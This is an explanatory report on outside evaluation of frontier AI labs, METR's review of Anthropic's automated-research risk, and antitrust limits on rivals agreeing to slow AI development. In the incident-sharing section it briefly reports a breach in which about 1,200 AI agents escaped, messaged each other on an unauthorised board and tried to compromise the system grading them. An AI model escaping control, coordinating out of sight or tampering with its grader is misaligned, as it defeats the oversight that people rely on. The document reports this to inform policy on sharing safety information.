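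METR's next review was much more thorough because it drew on the group's 11-week study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low for the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

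METR estimated the speed-up at 1.3 to 3 times, with the threshold near the middle of that range, so people could honestly disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed it. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the evidence as showing that it had. METR may not have changed Anthropic's mind, since the company cited future models when it declared the threshold met five days later, but the public pressure can't have made it easier to wait.

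Anthropic removed much of the evidence behind these findings. According to ETV Bharat, its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. METR concedes in its summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

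McCandlish's reason is a good one if the evidence describes how to speed up AI research. But redacting it would also help a company protect its lead, and outsiders cannot tell which motive led to a particular redaction. A second evaluator with the same access could at least check whether METR had interpreted the redacted evidence fairly. McCandlish said the project began before the embedded programme and was separate from it, so that programme has yet to produce a comparable test.

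### A disputed model, with a rival a month away

Suppose outside evaluators working inside a frontier company conclude that its new model is unsafe to release, but the company's own staff disagree, and a rival will release a similar model in a month.

| Arrangement | What it could do | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| First-tier evaluator at Anthropic | Warn the company | Warn the public without approval |
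| METR at Anthropic | Publish its objection and dispute redactions | Delay the release |
| Hassabis's body while testing is voluntary | Tell the developer that the model failed | Keep the model off the market |
| Hassabis's body once a pass is compulsory | Keep both models out of the United States until they pass | Stop either company using its model internally |
| The Standards Authority as planned | Hold both companies to one standard, if both belong | Impose any penalty yet announced |

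Under the White House accord, evaluators are also supposed to send their reports to the independent directors on the company's own board. Directors can overrule a chief executive, but they also answer to shareholders, who may worry about falling behind the rival.

Publication may hurt the company more than a private warning would. Customers might wait, some staff might object, and officials in Brussels or California would have evidence for an inquiry. But publication has to come in time. The rival in this example is about four weeks away, and METR's two reviews appeared 14 and 16 weeks after the date of the models they covered. METR can work faster when it tests a single model before release, as it did with Claude Opus 5.5 in September. A team already inside the company should be faster still, unless the argument over redactions takes the whole month.

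The company might refuse to wait even if everybody agreed on the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing the model now is worth 1 to the company and 1 to its customers, compared with waiting a month. A serious accident would cost the company 20 and everyone else 180, and another month of work would prevent it. The company puts the chance of an accident at 2 per cent. Its own expected loss is 0.4 (2 per cent of 20), less than the 1 it gains by releasing now, so it releases the model. But the expected loss to everyone, including the company, is 4 (2 per cent of 200), twice the total benefit of releasing now. Waiting would be better for society even if the company's estimate were right and the evaluators had exaggerated.

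If the evaluators are right and the chance is 10 per cent, the company's own expected loss rises to 2, so it too would gain by waiting. In the worst cases, it may therefore be enough for an evaluator to persuade the company's engineers. Persuasion will often fail for smaller risks that fall mostly on outsiders, so somebody needs the power to make the company wait.

The first company has less reason to wait alone when it has a rival. If the rival's model has the same fault and is released on schedule, the first company's delay prevents only one month of danger from the fault, and the company loses customers. METR's team at Anthropic can't examine the rival's model or tell the rival's engineers what it has found. A joint body could warn both companies and test both models against the same standard.

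Evaluators will sometimes be wrong, too. If they could block any release indefinitely, a mistaken objection might keep a useful medical model from patients for a year. A company could instead promise that a serious objection from its evaluators will trigger a 30-day delay, a second opinion from an evaluator it did not choose, and a published answer from its board. A false alarm would delay a release by 30 days at most, and the company would have to explain itself before overruling a valid objection. The promise would be much easier to keep if the company's rival had made it too, though two competitors that agree to hold back their products may have to justify the agreement to competition authorities.

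## Whether competition law lets rivals slow down together

A company can lawfully hold back its own model for as long as it likes. But if two rivals agree to hold back their models, customers can sue them and, in the worst cases, the US government can prosecute them. Four customers sued in September 2026, six days after the heads of the leading AI companies endorsed a slower pace.

### Why an agreement to slow down can be illegal

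Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, forbids contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would outlaw most business contracts, since even a café's promise to buy all its bread from one baker stops it from buying from another. Courts therefore read the Act as forbidding only unreasonable restraints, which they identify in two ways.

Some agreements between rivals almost always harm customers, so courts condemn them outright (*per se*) without examining their effect on the market. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. If a town's bakers agree to bake fewer loaves, they can't defend themselves by showing that bread stayed cheap. For most other agreements, courts apply the "rule of reason" and weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. For example, two bakers who build a mill together may need to agree on how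 to share it.

Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies considering such an agreement, warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as a limit on output. A promise to slow down collectively is much riskier legally than a plan to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable.

The companies would reply that they want to prevent a disaster, not raise profits. The Supreme Court heard a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen one, so clients could not compare prices. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the defence without deciding whether price competition made buildings less safe. It held that Congress had already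 chosen competition, and that anyone who thinks competition is too dangerous in a particular industry must ask Congress to change the law.

AI developers who blamed competition for unsafe models would be making much the same argument. They might do better to argue that a safety standard improves competition, because customers want safe models but can't judge safety. A court could weigh that benefit under the rule of reason. But this argument works best for dangers to customers, and most of the people harmed by an existential disaster would never have bought the product.

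American enforcers have also objected to agreements to slow innovation. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest car makers of agreeing to delay equipment that reduced exhaust pollution, and the companies settled that year without a trial. That delay made cars dirtier, whereas a delay in AI might make models safer, but in both cases rivals agree to improve their products more slowly.

### Ways to reduce the risk

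| Route | What it offers | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Open standard-setting | Courts usually apply the rule of reason if anyone affected can take part and the standard is voluntary | Using the standard to shut out a rival |
| The 2004 law on standards organisations | The rule of reason, and ordinary instead of triple damages if the organisation notifies the government in time | The companies that take part in the organisation |
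| Advance review by the Justice Department | A letter saying whether the department intends to challenge a plan | Lawsuits by customers or state governments |
| An exemption by statute | Protection from all antitrust suits, if Congress writes it that way | Anything outside the limits Congress sets |

An open process matters because companies have abused safety standards. In 1980 American makers of steel electrical conduit feared that a national fire-safety code would approve plastic conduit. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic, which lost by four votes. The Supreme Court later ruled that the steel conduit makers could be liable under the Sherman Act.

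The 2004 law extended an older one that protects joint research. Holland & Knight describe the protection as only partial, and the gap is serious for companies that want to slow down together. The older law covers research that companies do jointly, but generally not a promise to restrict their other research. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could use it for a shared safety laboratory, but not for an agreement to slow work in their own laboratories.

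The Justice Department's reviews usually take months, though in 2020 it promised answers within seven days for projects related to COVID-19. That same year the government used the Defense Production Act to let medical suppliers coordinate under its supervision and gave them a defence against antitrust claims. Congress could adapt this arrangement for AI, with officials attending the meetings and discussion limited to a narrow list of subjects.

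European law poses a similar problem. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty forbids agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing, with Daimler, not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An agreement can be exempt if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. Fladgate reported that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, has promised to invite the frontier companies to discuss how the EU could support pacing, but Article 101 would still apply.

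### Three agreements

**Sharing incident reports** carries the least legal risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls the statement a useful model for AI developers. A report on the Hugging Face breach, for example, could explain that about 1,200 agents escaped, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and tried to compromise the system grading them. Rivals could use these facts to check their own tests. They would not need the model's release date or training cost, and omitting those details would keep the report well away from anything resembling a cartel.

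**Adopting common tests before release** is riskier, but probably lawful if the tests are open to everyone and each company decides for itself how to act on its results. Fladgate described a cautious version that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating in September. Each would test the other's commercially available models through the ordinary developer interface, and neither would keep the other's data. Customers can already use these models, so the tests would reveal little about future plans.

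Musk suggested that competing AI companies test one another's models before release. That would catch faults earlier, but it would also show each company what its rivals were about to sell. An outside laboratory could run the tests instead and give each company only its own results. However, companies may need to know about each other's progress before they will slow down, and sharing that information makes a joint slowdown look more like collusion.

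**Capping the rate of capability growth** carries the most legal risk. Suppose four companies agree to limit how much better each new model may be than the last. Customers would get weaker models than competition would have produced, and a court might condemn the agreement outright. The companies could combine the cap with joint safety research, but they would have to show why the research needed the cap. A statute, or a limit imposed by the government, would be much safer legally.

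Companies can still copy one another without agreeing to anything. When Anthropic postponed its next training run until January, Google could have decided on its own to wait too. But publicly inviting a rival to do so carries some risk. In 2006 the FTC took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper inserts, because its executives had used a call with investors to propose ending a price war with its only rival. Valassis settled, although nobody had shown that the rival accepted.

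### The dispute over a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei asked the US government to mediate between the companies, "or at least enable" their discussions. He wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". An agency can promise not to bring a case, but it can't create a new exemption by itself, and its promise would not stop customers from suing.

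Altman said two days later that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said he saw no need for a waiver to talk about safety with rivals. He cited the airline industry as a precedent, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Amodei and Lehane may both be right. Companies probably don't need a waiver to discuss how an agent escaped, but they may need one to agree on limits to the rate of progress, which Amodei also wanted.

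The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, reacted with suspicion. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he told an audience in Washington on 15 September, meaning that established companies might be trying to protect themselves from challengers. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* notes that he was speaking personally and did not name Anthropic. In August he had called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious" and pointed to their almost weekly releases, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). A joint slowdown would reduce the competition he was praising.

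The Justice Department was more open to discussion. In April its acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, told Semafor that he would consider "creative solutions" but still wanted to stop unlawful collaboration (*DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). On 17 September Stanley Woodward, by then in charge of antitrust, said the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 cybersecurity guidance for AI. He offered a meeting to any frontier laboratory that wanted one, and said none had asked. Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reported that by 7 October AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The department does not appear to have issued any new AI guidance since then.

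The two agencies were already rewriting their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Until the new guidelines are issued, uncertainty can deter companies from cooperating even where the law would allow it. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warned that fear of antitrust scrutiny might stop clearly beneficial joint testing and information sharing. But the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests.

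In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts of varied political views how the law should treat rivals who agree that safety requires a slowdown. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One expert thought Congress would probably write a clumsy exemption. Another pointed out that industries had often used safety as an excuse for standards that restricted competition.

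The Chamber chose the experts and quoted them anonymously, so their answers are useful for understanding the legal arguments but don't show how common each view is among antitrust lawyers. One expert cited the engineers' case and doubted that agencies may weigh safety against lost competition at all. If that expert is right, guidance could reassure companies that share incident reports, but it would be a weak defence for companies that agree to cap progress.

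### The subscribers' lawsuit

In *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed in a federal court in California on 18 September, four paying users of AI chatbots are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under section 1 of the Sherman Act. They want to represent other subscribers across the United States. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, explains that the plaintiffs object to what they describe as replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint", but not to a company slowing down by itself.

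The plaintiffs, who have no leaked emails or secret witnesses, argue that Amodei publicly proposed the agreement and his rivals publicly accepted it. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, they treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety.

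Prices have not risen, but the subscribers say they will pay the same for a product that improves too slowly. They call this a "quality-adjusted overcharge" (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). Suppose, hypothetically, that 10 million people each paid $20 a month for a year and the slowdown made the service worth 5 per cent less. They would have lost $120 million. A court would triple this to $360 million, and the subscribers could collect all of it from any one of the companies.

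The subscribers would first have to prove that there was an agreement. The evidence for one looks weak, because Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay without promising anything specific, and none of the four companies announced a common limit. The subscribers also concede that no effect on products had yet appeared, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released new frontier models that autumn. Evidence from the companies' private meetings could matter more than the social media posts.

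In October, the subscribers opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to leave the joint case and take its dispute to private arbitration, according to Koenig (2026) in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*. The judge refused to separate the company from the case, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. No court has approved a nationwide group of plaintiffs, and no judge appears to have ruled on whether the allegations are strong enough to proceed. As of October, the first case conference was scheduled for 23 December.

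Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation. A cautious company lawyer may advise against a meeting about safety if a transcript could end up in court.

### Would a slowdown create a cartel?

Some critics think the real purpose of a slowdown would be to limit competition. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* points out that several frontier companies spend more than they earn, largely because each must keep building better models. If they all slowed down, they could spend less without fear that a rival would overtake them. New rules would also cost small companies more, relative to their size, and might drive out models whose weights anyone can download. Aidan Gomez of Cohere has made a similar charge.

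The classic statement of this suspicion is the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it mainly for their own benefit. A rule that costs every customer a dollar may give each company millions, so companies lobby much harder than customers do. For example, Stigler found that in the 1930s American states tended to set lower weight limits for lorries where railways faced more competition from them, and higher limits where farmers owned many lorries.

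Stigler listed four things an industry may want from the state, and each has a possible counterpart in AI:

- **subsidies**, such as public money for safety research;
- **barriers to new competitors**, such as expensive licences;
- **limits on substitutes**, such as restrictions on downloadable models;
- **help with fixing prices**, or in this case with limiting how fast products improve.

Stigler's theory explains why the companies' requests deserve suspicion, but it can't show that the danger is imaginary. Fire doors save lives even though their makers profit from fire regulations. The theory also fits some frontier companies better than others, since Zuckerberg and Huang opposed joint limits that might have protected their businesses too.

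A cartel and an honest pacing agreement need many of the same mechanisms, including a way to detect companies that break the agreement. The American Conservative compares Amodei's plan with the American railways' lobbying to make every company's rates public. Published rates exposed railways that secretly offered discounts, which helped the railways keep prices high. Embedded evaluators might similarly expose a developer that was secretly racing ahead. Verification therefore doesn't show that the companies have good intentions, and it is better to judge an agreement by what it restricts and who supervises it.

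A limit's effect on newcomers depends on which developers it covers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leading developer scores 100 on a measure of capability and a newcomer scores 70. If both gain 10 points a month, the newcomer never catches up. If a cap halves only the leader's pace, the newcomer draws level in six months. An expensive licence required of every developer would protect the leader's position much better than such a cap, so the charge that limits shield leading developers from competition is stronger against licences and costly tests than against a cap on the frontier alone.

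Exempting smaller developers from the most extensive requirements, as California does, would answer part of the objection. But training is getting cheaper, so a developer should lose its exemption once its model reaches dangerous capabilities. Governments could pay for small companies' tests.

Open models, which people can download, are harder to accommodate. According to The American Conservative, Hugging Face analysed the July attack with GLM, an open Chinese model, because Claude's safeguards blocked questions about cybersecurity. Tight restrictions on open models could take away a useful defence, but a full exemption could let a developer publish a model that helps people make biological weapons. Testing only the most capable open models would leave most others alone.

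Putting a public agency in charge would solve most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal limit have not made a private deal. The Supreme Court has held since 1961 that rivals may lobby together for a law, even one that harms competition. Frontier companies can therefore jointly ask Congress for a cap that they could not safely agree on among themselves. Amodei wrote that regulating all American frontier companies would be the most effective way to pace them.

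Stigler's theory was about regulation by the state, so a public agency would not fully resolve his concern. The agency would need its own experts and funding, and it would have to hear from small developers and customers as well as the companies it regulates. Congress could also restrict an exemption to training limits and safety tests, bar the companies from discussing prices, customers or wages, and have the exemption expire after a year. A newcomer could then plan for the end of the training limits, though the companies might lobby to renew them long after the safety work was done.
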